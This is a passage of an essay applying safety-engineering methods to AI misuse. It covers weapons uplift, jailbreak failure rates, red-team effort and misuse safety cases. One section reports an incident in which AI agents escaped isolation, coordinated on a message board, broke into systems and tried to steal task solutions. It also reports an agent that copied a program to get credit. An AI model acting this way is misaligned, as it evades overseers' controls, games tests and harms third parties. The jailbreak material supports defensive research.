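Apart from the question of intent, fraud may not fit the definitions of harm in safety standards. ISO/IEC's definition includes damage to property, but it is doubtful that a stolen bank balance counts as damaged property. ISO 12100 is narrower and covers only physical injury and damage to health. An engineer could therefore agree that fraud is predictable and still find that it falls outside her analysis. The NIST draft includes risks to economic security and recommends that developers work with others to protect people from fraud that uses AI.

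The weapons builder is the reverse case, because the harm is obvious but the behaviour is rare. ISO/IEC's guide refers to what is predictable from "the collective experience of the end user population", which includes very few people who try to grow pathogens as weapons. Rarity doesn't justify ignoring this case, because Standards Malaysia's text requires engineers to consider the highest foreseeable severity of harm even if it is not very probable. The probability of an attack would then be a separate estimate.

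### Whether a forecast makes misuse foreseeable

OpenAI told the court in the Florida case that it could not have known what the gunman planned. This could be true even if the company expected that somebody would one day use ChatGPT to plan a shooting. If one user in ten million would do this, a product with 100 million users has about ten such users. A carmaker doesn't know which drivers will watch films at the wheel either, but ISO 21448 still requires it to plan for them. Safety standards cover kinds of behaviour, while a court may also have to decide what a company should have known about one person.

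AI developers already document some kinds of deliberate misuse that they predict. Anthropic and OpenAI have thresholds for models that could help people make biological weapons, and a company that followed the NIST draft would have a list of likely attackers before it trained a model. Such a company would have difficulty arguing later that nobody could have predicted those uses.

A developer's forecast of a misuse does not settle whether that misuse was "readily predictable". A careful developer also writes threat profiles for events that it considers possible but very unlikely, and the phrase seems to require more than that. It would also be perverse if misuse became foreseeable only because someone had written it down, since a company that never looked for misuse would then have the least to answer for. The CEN and CENELEC paper avoids this problem by basing its test on what a manufacturer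 could anticipate from common knowledge of the product. Under that test, forecasts by a developer and its competitors are evidence of what the developer could have known.

Under the CEN and CENELEC paper, fraud counts as abuse because it is unlawful, even if a developer confidently predicts it. The definitions in ISO/IEC's guide and the AI Act don't require the behaviour to be lawful, so read literally, they can cover fraud that a developer has good reason to expect. The Act's drafters may not have meant this, since Recital 110 refers to "intentional misuse" as a concern with general-purpose models without using the defined term "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

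The disagreement is about who should be responsible for preventing deliberate harm. Most manufacturers can reasonably be excused. A company that makes kitchen knives can predict that somebody will stab someone with one, but it cannot do much to prevent this without making the knife useless, and the police are better placed to deal with the attacker. A company that runs a language model on its own computers has more control, because it handles every request and can refuse some of them. If it publishes the model's weights, it becomes more like the knife maker, though it can still decide not to publish the next model.

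A developer who accepts responsibility for deliberate misuse must still decide how much risk to tolerate. ISO/IEC base tolerable risk on the current values of society. Under the NIST draft, a developer should instead consider its own risk tolerance, which may reflect its legal obligations. Two companies could therefore both follow the draft and reach opposite decisions about releasing equally dangerous models.

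## Whether harm from competence can be redescribed as a failure

A developer who accepts responsibility for deliberate misuse can add a requirement to the specification, such as "the model shall not materially help a person build a weapon". A model that gives such help has broken the requirement. Engineers call that a failure, and they have decades of practice in analysing failures. On this view, fault-oriented analysis could always have covered harm from competence, and developers had only left out a requirement.

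The argument has three premises: someone can write a safety requirement against any harm, breaking a requirement is a failure, and fault-oriented analysis can represent failures. If the argument holds, AI companies could adopt the existing methods nearly unchanged. The widow's complaint in the Florida case would be an ordinary complaint that a product lacked an alarm. The conclusion is probably true in the weak sense that an analyst can always add a row to her table for the harm. But the row may not help her much, because most of the difficult work is finding the harm before she adds the row and estimating its probability afterwards.

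### Finding the requirement

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) uses guidewords like those that carmakers apply under ISO 26262. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, list "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than" among them. For a chatbot whose function is to answer questions, an analyst might write this:

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible harm |
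|---|---|---|
| Omission | The model doesn't answer | A nurse doesn't learn that two drugs are dangerous together |
| Commission | The model answers a question that nobody asked | A patient follows unrequested advice to stop taking a medicine |
| Too much | The answer is far longer than the user needs | A reader misses the warning on the fourth page |
| Other than | The answer is wrong | A nurse gives ten times the right dose |

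These are all worth finding, but again none involves someone misusing a correct answer. An analyst could list "the model answers a weapons builder" under "commission" (providing something when the designers did not intend it), but the guideword would then serve only as a reminder of a hazard that someone had found in another way.

A defender of the argument can reply that engineers always have to identify a hazard before they can write a requirement to prevent it. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives an example from automated driving. The system requirement is that the car gets into the right lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another driver accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Nobody could derive that limit from the task of choosing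 a lane, because someone first had to think of collisions. Engineers likewise knew from chemistry that a reactor could overheat before they wrote a requirement for its vents.

This reply seems right, and it saves the premise for any harm that people have already thought of. For other harms, the guidewords help much less with a model's competence than with its mistakes, so the developer has to begin with threat profiles, capability tests, or a method such as STPA that starts from losses.

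### The same answer for different users

A requirement about weapons builders also depends on information about the user that the model may not have. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this point in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment, is otherwise an ordinary email. The fraudster can ask the model for the text and add the link himself, so a model would have to refuse to write any emails to avoid writing phishing emails.

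They say much the same about biology, where most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about general laboratory work. Disinformation doesn't require false statements. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones, and a model that refuses to write anything false could still summarise the true stories.

The developer can try to avoid the problem by writing a requirement about questions instead of people. Let $q$ be the share of people asking a question who mean harm, $L$ the expected harm from answering one of them, and $c$ the cost of refusing a harmless user. Refusing everyone is then better than answering everyone if

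$$qL > (1-q)c$$

The figures in the following two examples are made up. Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests for a business email comes from a fraudster, who causes an average loss of \$500, and a refusal costs anyone else \$1. The expected loss is 5 cents from writing the email and about \$1 from refusing, so the model should write it. Now suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who ask for a certain step in weapons production mean harm, that answering one of them causes an expected \$1 million in damage, and that refusing a legitimate researcher costs \$50. The expected loss is \$1,000 from answering and about \$50 from refusing, so the model should refuse.

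One advantage of requiring a model to refuse a certain question is that testers can check whether it does. But breaking that requirement is different from causing harm. The model fails if it answers the weapons question, though 999 of every 1,000 people who get the answer mean no harm. It also meets its specification when it writes the fraudster's email, even though someone loses money as a result.

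Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions for content that is harmful no matter who asks for it, such as sexual images of children. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that the model can't determine whether the subject consented. They still think a blanket refusal to produce nude images is a worthwhile trade-off, since users lose much less than they would if the model refused to write emails.

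Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. A reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, similarly objected in a comment that the essay conflates the claim that a model's properties aren't enough to ensure safety with the claim that they can't pose a safety problem. The inequality sometimes favours refusal, which supports both objections. The essay is more convincing about where to put the remaining defences. An email scanner that looks for malicious links, for example, has a narrow job, and an engineer can say exactly when it has failed.

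### What a general-purpose model could fail to do

Khlaaf's definition of failure, taken from an international vocabulary for software engineering, also includes a system's inability to perform within specified limits. A model that helps someone build a weapon hasn't lost any ability, so calling its help a failure requires treating the prohibition on that help as one of those limits.

If a system has only one job, its limits follow fairly easily from that job. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes a hypothetical system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", and argues that its engineer has made it safe however intelligent the model inside is. A general-purpose model has no single job from which to derive such limits. McDermid and colleagues note that looking for deviations works for conventional systems because their scope is narrow enough to specify what they would be deviating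 from. They call extending this method to general-purpose AI speculative.

They describe a similar difficulty with a much simpler product. Under ISO 26262, a supplier may analyse a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into. One of the authors advised on a flat electric motor for cars, which a carmaker might fit to each wheel or only to the rear axle. Analysing every possible arrangement was harder than analysing an actual car. A language model can go into far more kinds of product than a motor can.

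Khlaaf therefore wants developers to define an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. A self-driving car's domain might be motorways in clear weather. She wants AI developers to describe the application, the users and the people affected, and to assess the risks of each intended use separately. She points out that aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

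However, a developer can forbid one behavior without listing everything a model may do. The safety goal that a car shall not brake at full force on an empty road doesn't specify the car's other functions. AI developers also write such rules. McDermid and colleagues cite OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave and includes rules on privacy and creators' rights. A general-purpose model can therefore fail to follow a rule even if nobody has specified its whole function.

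How well this redescription works depends on the rule. Two engineers with a thermometer will agree on whether a reactor passed 120 degrees, but they may disagree about whether a chemistry lesson "materially" helped someone build a weapon. They could replace "materially" with a measured uplift, but they would then be judging the model's effect across many users, so no single answer would be the failure.

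Khlaaf, who later wrote the critique of AI companies' standards with West, has another reason not to redescribe harm from competence as a failure. In her view, safety engineering begins with the harm a system can do while meeting its specification. She argues that AI developers have confused this with "value alignment", which means making a system's goals and behaviour match human values. She considers value alignment only a kind of system requirement, because it states what stakeholders want the system to do. A developer who assumes a system is safe because it does what they want has skipped the risk assessment. She recommends basing that assessment on MIL-STD-882E, an American military standard.

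Her view allows part of the redescription, because a safety requirement is still a requirement and a safeguard that doesn't meet it has failed. But the danger that made the safeguard necessary came from the model's normal operation, just as the reactor's heat came from a reaction that was working as designed. Calling the whole sequence a failure hides the difference between the failed safeguard and the source of the danger. It also makes it easier for a company to claim that a model is safe because it broke no rule, even if nobody looked for harms the rules don't cover.

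### Failures without a failure rate

McDermid and colleagues describe the science behind traditional safety analysis as modelling the causal links between faults and failures. Two of its main tools differ in whether they can include harm from a model's correct answer. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start from the ways each component can fail and work out the effects on the system. A correct answer is not a way of failing, so the analysis never starts from one. In fault tree analysis, engineers start from the hazard and work down to whatever could combine to cause it. An analyst can put "someone uses the model to build a weapon" at the top of the tree and include a branch where the model answers correctly.

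The resulting tree is unusual. If $N$ people a year ask the model for help with a weapon, the expected number who succeed might be

$$F = N \times p_{pass} \times p_{correct} \times p_{build}$$

Here $p_{pass}$ is the chance that the safeguards let a request through, $p_{correct}$ is the chance that the answer is then right, and $p_{build}$ is the chance that a person with the right answer goes on to build the weapon. If a new version of the model raises $p_{correct}$ from 0.5 to 0.9 and nothing else changes, $F$ rises by a factor of 1.8. In most fault trees, a more reliable component never makes the accident more likely, but here it does. Reliability engineers call such a tree non-coherent, but they can still calculate with it, so fault trees can represent harm from competence, at least in theory.

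The analyst still has to find the four numbers. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil engineer, observes that safety engineers usually have years or decades of data and detailed causal models, while AI companies "have benchmarks". A benchmark might help estimate $p_{correct}$, but it doesn't measure how many people want to build weapons, and it is of little help in estimating $p_{build}$, which depends on equipment, materials and skill.

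McDermid and colleagues note that traditional engineering can set targets of one dangerous failure in a million operations or hours, while jailbreaks have succeeded tens of percent of the time in tests. They add that the gap might matter less than it appears to, because an acceptable rate depends on what people use the model for, which the companies' frameworks largely leave out. A successful jailbreak is also not always a dangerous failure, since it may only produce a rude poem.

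The best reply is that safety engineers already analyse failures whose rate they can't measure, such as software mistakes under IEC 61508. A developer could likewise rely on careful work for a model's prohibitions, so the lack of a failure rate would be no special objection. But Khlaaf doubts that careful work supports the same confidence here. Many techniques that justify trust in conventional software, such as formal verification, have no established equivalent for these models. Designers also choose only how a model learns, and what it learns depends on training.

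Google DeepMind had proposed a safety case that would keep the number of incidents below a set level. If an incident means a catastrophe, any number above zero seems too high. McDermid and colleagues suggest counting an incident whenever a safeguard has to act, so that the developer has something to measure well before anyone gets hurt. This count would miss attackers whose requests looked harmless, because they wouldn't set off the safeguards.

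They also say that Google DeepMind's critical capability levels "are not hazards or failure modes" in traditional terms, and are perhaps closer to what aviation engineers call particular risks. Their example is an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. A capable model could also defeat several protections at the same time, but the comparison fits the cause less well, because the engine has to break first and the model could do this without malfunctioning.

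### Weapons capability in a safety argument

Redescription may also be unnecessary, because engineers can put a capability into a safety argument without calling it a failure. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) do this in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, using a standard kind of diagram that links claims to the reasoning and evidence for them. The main claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two hazardous events appear below it: the model's capability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. The developer then has to show how it controls each event during development, at deployment and afterwards.

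Their example of risk reduction follows the usual order, as a chemical company would with a toxic substance it can't do without. The capability comes from information in the training data, which the developer can't completely remove because there is so much of it. The developer then trains the model on people's judgements of its answers, and trains it again to catch harmful requests that the earlier training missed. Someone in the company decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

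Feakins and colleagues adopt ISO/IEC's definitions, but a capability isn't really an event. It fits better under "hazard", and the hazardous event would be a weapons builder getting the model's help. That is easy to correct, but their example is harder to reconcile with their reason for applying these methods to frontier AI. They argue that frontier AI can meet a common definition of a safety-critical system, which is a system whose failure could cause death or serious damage. A model that works perfectly while helping someone build a weapon might not meet that definition.

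Their diagram also depends on someone having found the two hazardous events. They took these events from earlier work by AI safety researchers and say it is still unclear which events developers should identify. They show that a conventional safety argument can include harm from competence, but the form of the argument doesn't help anyone find that harm.

### A bug-finding model and a model with no operator

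A model that finds security flaws gives the same report to a browser's developer, who will fix the flaw, and to a criminal, who will exploit it. A requirement about the report's content would therefore stop both or neither. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers, which suggests a requirement that the company must not give criminals access. Giving a criminal access is then a failure, and the company can test its checks by having someone apply under a false identity.

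That redescription is useful, but it places the failure in the admissions process, and it doesn't cover all the harm. Even if the model and OpenAI's checks both worked, an honest customer might take three months to fix a flaw while a careless employee passes the report around.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that open models added little risk in automated flaw-finding beyond that of the tools attackers already had. That judgement needs revisiting now that a model has helped researchers write exploits for hundreds of flaws in Linux. Their argument about context doesn't depend on that judgement, because a report of a flaw is still as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

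Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody has to operate safeguards or watch for misuse. A user can remove the model's refusals on his own computer, and the altered model no longer matches the developer's specification. If it then helps him build a weapon, it's hard to say what has failed. The developer could adopt a rule against publishing any model that would materially help a weapons builder once its safeguards were removed. Breaking that rule would resemble a systematic fault, like the mistyped temperature limit that went into every plant using the same program. However, the plant's supplier can send out a correction, while a developer who releases a less capable model can't make anyone switch to it.

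### The Hugging Face incident

In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, AI agents both showed high skill and departed from their instructions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. It had isolated the models from the internet, and had reduced their usual safeguards to see what they were capable of. Agents running on these models got around the isolation, left messages for one another on a shared internal service, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face.

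The agents were mostly trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators believe an agent inferred that the company might host the solutions and tried to get them instead of solving the task. The intrusion didn't improve the agents' scores.

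This harm can readily be redescribed as a failure without inventing a requirement, because OpenAI had meant the agents to stay isolated and to attack only the test software. Their behaviour was therefore a malfunction even in ISO 26262's sense of behaviour that departs from design intent. The guideword "other than" might have led an analyst to consider that an agent could get the answer by means other than solving the task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, and later understood that models had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

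Even so, somebody has to decide which specification counts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools didn't work, and that some were rewarded for it. One agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and got credit for completing the task. That agent met the specification if it is whatever the training rewards, but failed if it is what OpenAI's researchers wanted. Although the reward shaped the model, ISO's reference to design intent favours the researchers' specification.

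People and safeguards also failed in more familiar ways. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent use the message board. A conventional investigation could deal with both failures.

The incident is of little use for estimating failure rates. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* quotes OpenAI's finding that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop by a factor of more than 100 under the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. A rate measured in one setting could therefore be wrong by a factor of 100 in another. California, which sued OpenAI over the break-in in November, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK. No court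 has tested the claim, and even an accurate count would not give a rate without the number of test runs. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA é "próximo de zero"* (2026) adds that measuring such failures doesn't produce a rate for a future catastrophe.

The severity depended mostly on the model's competence. OpenAI says that most cheating of this kind is simple, such as looking up an answer on a public website, and that it has become more complex as models have become more capable. A weaker model with the same tendency would have searched for the solutions and stopped when it couldn't get access to them. An analyst could fairly have rated the failure mode "looks for the answer elsewhere" as a nuisance in an older model. In the new model, she would have had to rate the same failure mode as a possible attack on another company, and she would have known to do so only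 if someone had measured what the model could do.

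## Misuse safeguards as safety functions, with jailbreaks as failures

Engineers who follow IEC 61508 assign a probability of failure to a reactor's safety function, not to the reactor itself. A developer can analyze a language model the same way, treating the model's capabilities as the source of danger and assigning the failure rate to its safeguards.

### Reactor terms for a language model

Engineers speak of a demand when the equipment gets into a state where it needs the safety function, and of a spurious trip when the function acts without need. With those two terms, the comparison looks like this:

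| IEC 61508 | Chemical reactor | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment under control | The vessel with its pumps and pipes | The model with its capabilities |
| Hazardous event | The vessel bursts | A weapons builder gets the model's help |
| Demand | The temperature rises too high | Someone makes a harmful request |
| Safety function | Shut off the inflow and open the vents | Refuse, block or redirect the request |
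| Dangerous failure | The vents stay shut | A jailbreak gets the request through |
| Spurious trip | The vents open at a normal temperature | The safeguards refuse a harmless request |
| Probability of failure on demand | The share of overheatings that the function misses | The share of harmful requests that get through |

Strictly, the jailbreak is the cause, and the failure is that the safeguards let the request through. The question about the busy building fits this description less well, because no safety function failed when the model answered it.

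The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way around some of the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Three days after the model's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone in June 2026 and restored access on 1 July. The model itself was unchanged, but Anthropic had trained a new classifier that detects requests using the Amazon technique and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In safety engineering terms, the suspension was close to a plant shutdown, the new classifier is a better sensor, and an answer from the weaker model is the safe state.

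The comparison also separates how badly a safeguard failed from how much the failure mattered. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, several less capable models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 found in the Amazon report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These findings come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. If the findings are right, the safeguard failed on demand, but the uplift from that failure was close to zero.

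### How capability sets the safeguard's target

For the reactor, the highest acceptable probability of failure is the tolerable frequency of harm divided by the frequency of harm without protection. For a model, much of the evidence about harm without protection comes from capability tests with the safeguards off. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports on one such test in December 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra attack a simulated company network with no human defenders. Both completed what was then AISI's hardest test. AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", so a developer that used it to estimate the danger might set too lenient a target for its safeguards.

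A model that isn't capable enough to be dangerous needs no safety function. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. An inability case is an argument that the model lacks the necessary capability. Once capability tests rule that argument out, the developer needs a control case, which is an argument that its safeguards are good enough.

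Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, give an example of a limit that such a case might have to meet. They would call a risk unacceptable if the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is $10^{-7}$ per year or more. Suppose that a model without safeguards would lead to such an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per year. The safeguards could then fail on at most

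$$\frac{10^{-7}}{10^{-4}} = 0.001$$

of demands, or 1 in 1,000. If the next version of the model is five times as dangerous, the limit falls to 1 in 5,000.

The 1 in 10,000 is made up, and a capability test alone could not provide a real figure, because the figure also depends on how many people attempt such an attack. But even without a reliable figure, the division shows that "our safeguards block 99% of attacks" is an incomplete safety claim, because it leaves out what the model can help people do in the 1% of attacks that get through.

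### What one failure in 100 allows

A probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 lies on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Anthropic says that its new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, which corresponds to a PFD below 0.01 for that one technique. Suppose that a developer achieves 0.01 for harmful requests of every kind. If 1,000 such requests arrive and each has the same independent chance of getting through, the expected number of successes is

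$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10$$

The reactor in the earlier example overheated once a year, but a popular chatbot might get 1,000 harmful requests in a day. IEC 61508 counts dangerous failures per hour for functions that act this often. Ten failures a day is about 0.4 per hour, but even the least strict level allows fewer than one in 100,000 hours. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the chatbot, because a single answer seldom leads to injury, while a burst vessel can kill a worker.

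An attacker can also try again. If one person makes 200 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

If a single success is all he needs, the safeguards have reduced his chance of getting the answer from 100% to 87%. The developer's figure of 99% is correct for each request, but it greatly overstates the protection against this attacker. To limit his chance to 1% over 200 attempts, the safeguards would need a PFD of about 0.00005 per request, which is in the SIL 4 band.

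Limiting the number of attempts is probably easier than lowering the PFD. If the developer halves the PFD to 0.005, the attacker's chance of success over 200 attempts is still 63%. If it leaves the PFD at 0.01 but bans the attacker's account after ten attempts, the chance is just under 10%. Account bans can therefore reduce risk more than a modest improvement to a classifier, provided the attacker can't open another account.

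### Where the reactor's assumptions fail

These calculations treat harmful requests like overheatings, which occur regardless of which sensor is weak that day. But an attacker looks for a weakness and then makes the request that exploits it. The average failure rate over all harmful requests may therefore be a poor guide to the failure rate on requests from a determined attacker.

A survey by Tech Against Terrorism, a research group in London, shows how much the failure rate can vary with who the user claims to be. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the group tested 134 models with 627 requests that a terrorist planning an attack would need answered. All but two of the models gave some useful information. When the user claimed to be a terrorist, just under 2% of requests got a usable response, but when he claimed to be a safety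 researcher, 16.9% did. A tester could report either number as the PFD, but the higher one is more relevant because an attacker can make whichever claim works. The group wants governments to support tests such as its own, so it would help if someone else repeated the survey.

Attackers can also choose between companies, taking a request that one model refuses to another with weaker safeguards. A plant, by contrast, is no more likely to overheat because other plants have better valves.

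The 87% figure depends on the attempts being independent, and they may not be. If the safeguards miss 1% of requests because they don't cover a few obscure topics, an attacker interested in some other topic could fail all 200 times. Another attacker might learn something from each refusal, so that his hundredth attempt is much more likely to succeed than his first. The calculation illustrates how small probabilities add up, but the true figure could be well above or below 87%.

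The largest departure from independence comes when people share a jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that the institute had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system it had tested. These jailbreaks extracted forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would have supplied it. For anyone who has such a jailbreak, the PFD is close to 1. If 5% of harmful requests come from people who have it, the expected number of successes among 1,000 requests is

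$$1{,}000 \times (0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.01) \approx 60$$

instead of 10. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause defeats the protection in many places at once. As with the mistyped temperature limit, adding more copies of the same protection would not help.

Adding different safeguards helps more, but less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Suppose that refusal training and a classifier each miss 1 harmful request in 10. If their failures are independent, only 1 in 100 gets past both. If half the requests that get past the first also get past the second, 1 in 20 gets past both. Some dependence seems likely, since the same company usually builds both safeguards and may train them on similar examples.

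Refusal training raises a further difficulty because it is part of the model. Part 5 of IEC 61508 illustrates common-cause failures that affect both a safety system and the control system of the equipment it protects. Engineers can reduce these failures by giving the two systems separate sensors and computers, but developers can't do that for refusal training because the same network that refuses would otherwise answer. A separate classifier is more independent, but it is usually a smaller model, and AISI warns that it may not understand everything a more capable model and its user can communicate to each other. In data from a public competition, AISI found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack.

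Failure rates also change much faster for software safeguards than for valves. A safeguard can fail for thousands of people on the day someone posts a jailbreak, but the developer can also repair it quickly. Suppose a new universal jailbreak appears once a month. If the developer takes a day to find and fix each one, its safeguards are open to attack about 3% of the time. If it takes two weeks, they are open almost half the time. A single PFD measured before release can't represent this, because it leaves out how long repairs take.

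### Attackers' effort as a measure

Testers therefore often measure how much work it takes to defeat a safeguard, using red teams, groups of people who pose as attackers and report what they find to the developer. AISI tested two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse with a publicly known method. The later system required more than 7 hours and a new jailbreak, roughly 40 times as much effort.

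Biology is one of the best defended areas. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, gives jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI says that some safeguards cover only one category of request, and that a category with few harmless uses may be easier to defend without hindering ordinary users. Computer security has many harmless uses, but safeguards there have also become harder to defeat. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

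FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures in dollars how hard a model is to jailbreak. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks and ran them against each of four leading models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological or cyber threats. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding one at about \$58 for Grok 4.5 and \$278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost for those models is estimated to be above \$14,200.

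If a model withstands 1,500 independent attacks, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 500 attacks of the same kind would succeed. But an attacker may invent a different kind, and FAR.AI describes its test as a minimum standard that uses only published techniques. The other two models' failures are stronger evidence, because a company whose safeguards fail against known attacks costing less than \$300 can't plausibly argue that nobody will find those attacks.

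Effort is a more informative measure than a PFD because it doesn't assume that attackers try at random. But AISI's times are for experts, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer to develop such a jailbreak. If an expert publishes one, though, a novice may need only a few minutes to copy it. Seven hours also means little until it is compared with the time the whole attack would take. It would deter a bored teenager, but not a group that has already spent a year on its plan.

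### The safety case by Clymer and colleagues

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses attackers' effort to estimate risk. Its hypothetical developer has a model that, without safeguards, could help people cause large-scale harm, and wants to show that safeguards keep the expected harm below some threshold. The attackers are novices with less than \$30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

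The developer trains the model to refuse and uses classifiers to check requests and answers. It verifies customers' identities, bans those who keep making suspicious requests, and pays people who report jailbreaks. Every 24 hours it retrains the model and the classifiers on any new jailbreaks it has found.

To test these safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps an attacker would need help with. A red team then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each member gets answered over the hours they spend trying. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as useful as the unprotected model's answer).

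The developer gives the red team several advantages over real attackers. Its members can take the requests in any order, so they can start with the easiest. They can also search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them. They earn bonuses for succeeding and own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass. The developer doesn't ban anyone during the main test, because constant bans would leave little time for testing the other safeguards. Instead, it adds the delay a ban would have caused, which a second red team measures by trying to get around the identity checks.

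The next step is what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Let $a$ be the expected number of attempts, $D$ the expected damage from a successful one, $p(t)$ the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time $t$ on it, and $f_T(t)$ the probability density of the time attackers are willing to spend. The risk is then

$$R = aD \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

The developer calculates this once for a world without the model and once for a world with the protected model. The difference is the risk that releasing the model adds:

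$$U = R_{post} - R_{none}$$

The red team's results determine how $p(t)$ changes when the safeguards are on. If an attacker makes $Q$ requests per day and needs an extra time $E(r)$ to get past the safeguards for $r$ requests, then

$$p_{post}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{pre}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here $p_{pre}$ is the chance of success with the unprotected model. An attacker who faces safeguards reaches the same chance of success, but later.

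Suppose an attempt takes 90 requests at 3 per day, and an attacker who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success. (These figures are made up, except for the 3 per day, which Clymer and colleagues take as the most a novice could benefit from.) With an unprotected model, the work takes 30 days, and 40% of attackers persist that long. Getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, and 5% persist for all 90 days. Without any model, the work takes 150 days, and 1% persist.

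| | Days needed | Attackers who persist | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 150 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Unprotected model | 30 | 40% | 4% |
| Protected model | 90 | 5% | 0.5% |

The unprotected model adds 3.9 percentage points to the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the protected model adds 0.4. The safeguards have therefore removed about nine-tenths of the uplift. A persistent attacker still eventually gets an answer to all 90 requests, so by the PFD measure the safeguards would have failed every time. For slow projects, then, much of a safeguard's benefit can come from the time it makes the attacker waste.

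The developer also follows three rules. It doesn't release a model whose estimated risk is above the threshold. After release, it keeps the red team working, because far more people are now looking for jailbreaks. If the red team's results suggest that the risk will exceed the threshold, the developer corrects the problem within a month, restricting access to the model if nothing else works.

Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, to see whether a month is fast enough. The risk rises gradually because attackers still need time to do the work, and with the example settings it takes three months to reach the threshold. Engineers do a similar calculation when they work out how long a reactor can keep heating before the operators have to act.

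This describes misuse better than a PFD does, because it accounts for shared jailbreaks and the developer's response. But its results depend heavily on its inputs. Clymer and colleagues call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and they support many of the claims in the safety case with expert judgement. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't lead more people to attempt an attack, which seems optimistic. AISI staff helped write the paper, and AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as one possible path. AISI expects developers to adapt it, in some cases with stricter thresholds.

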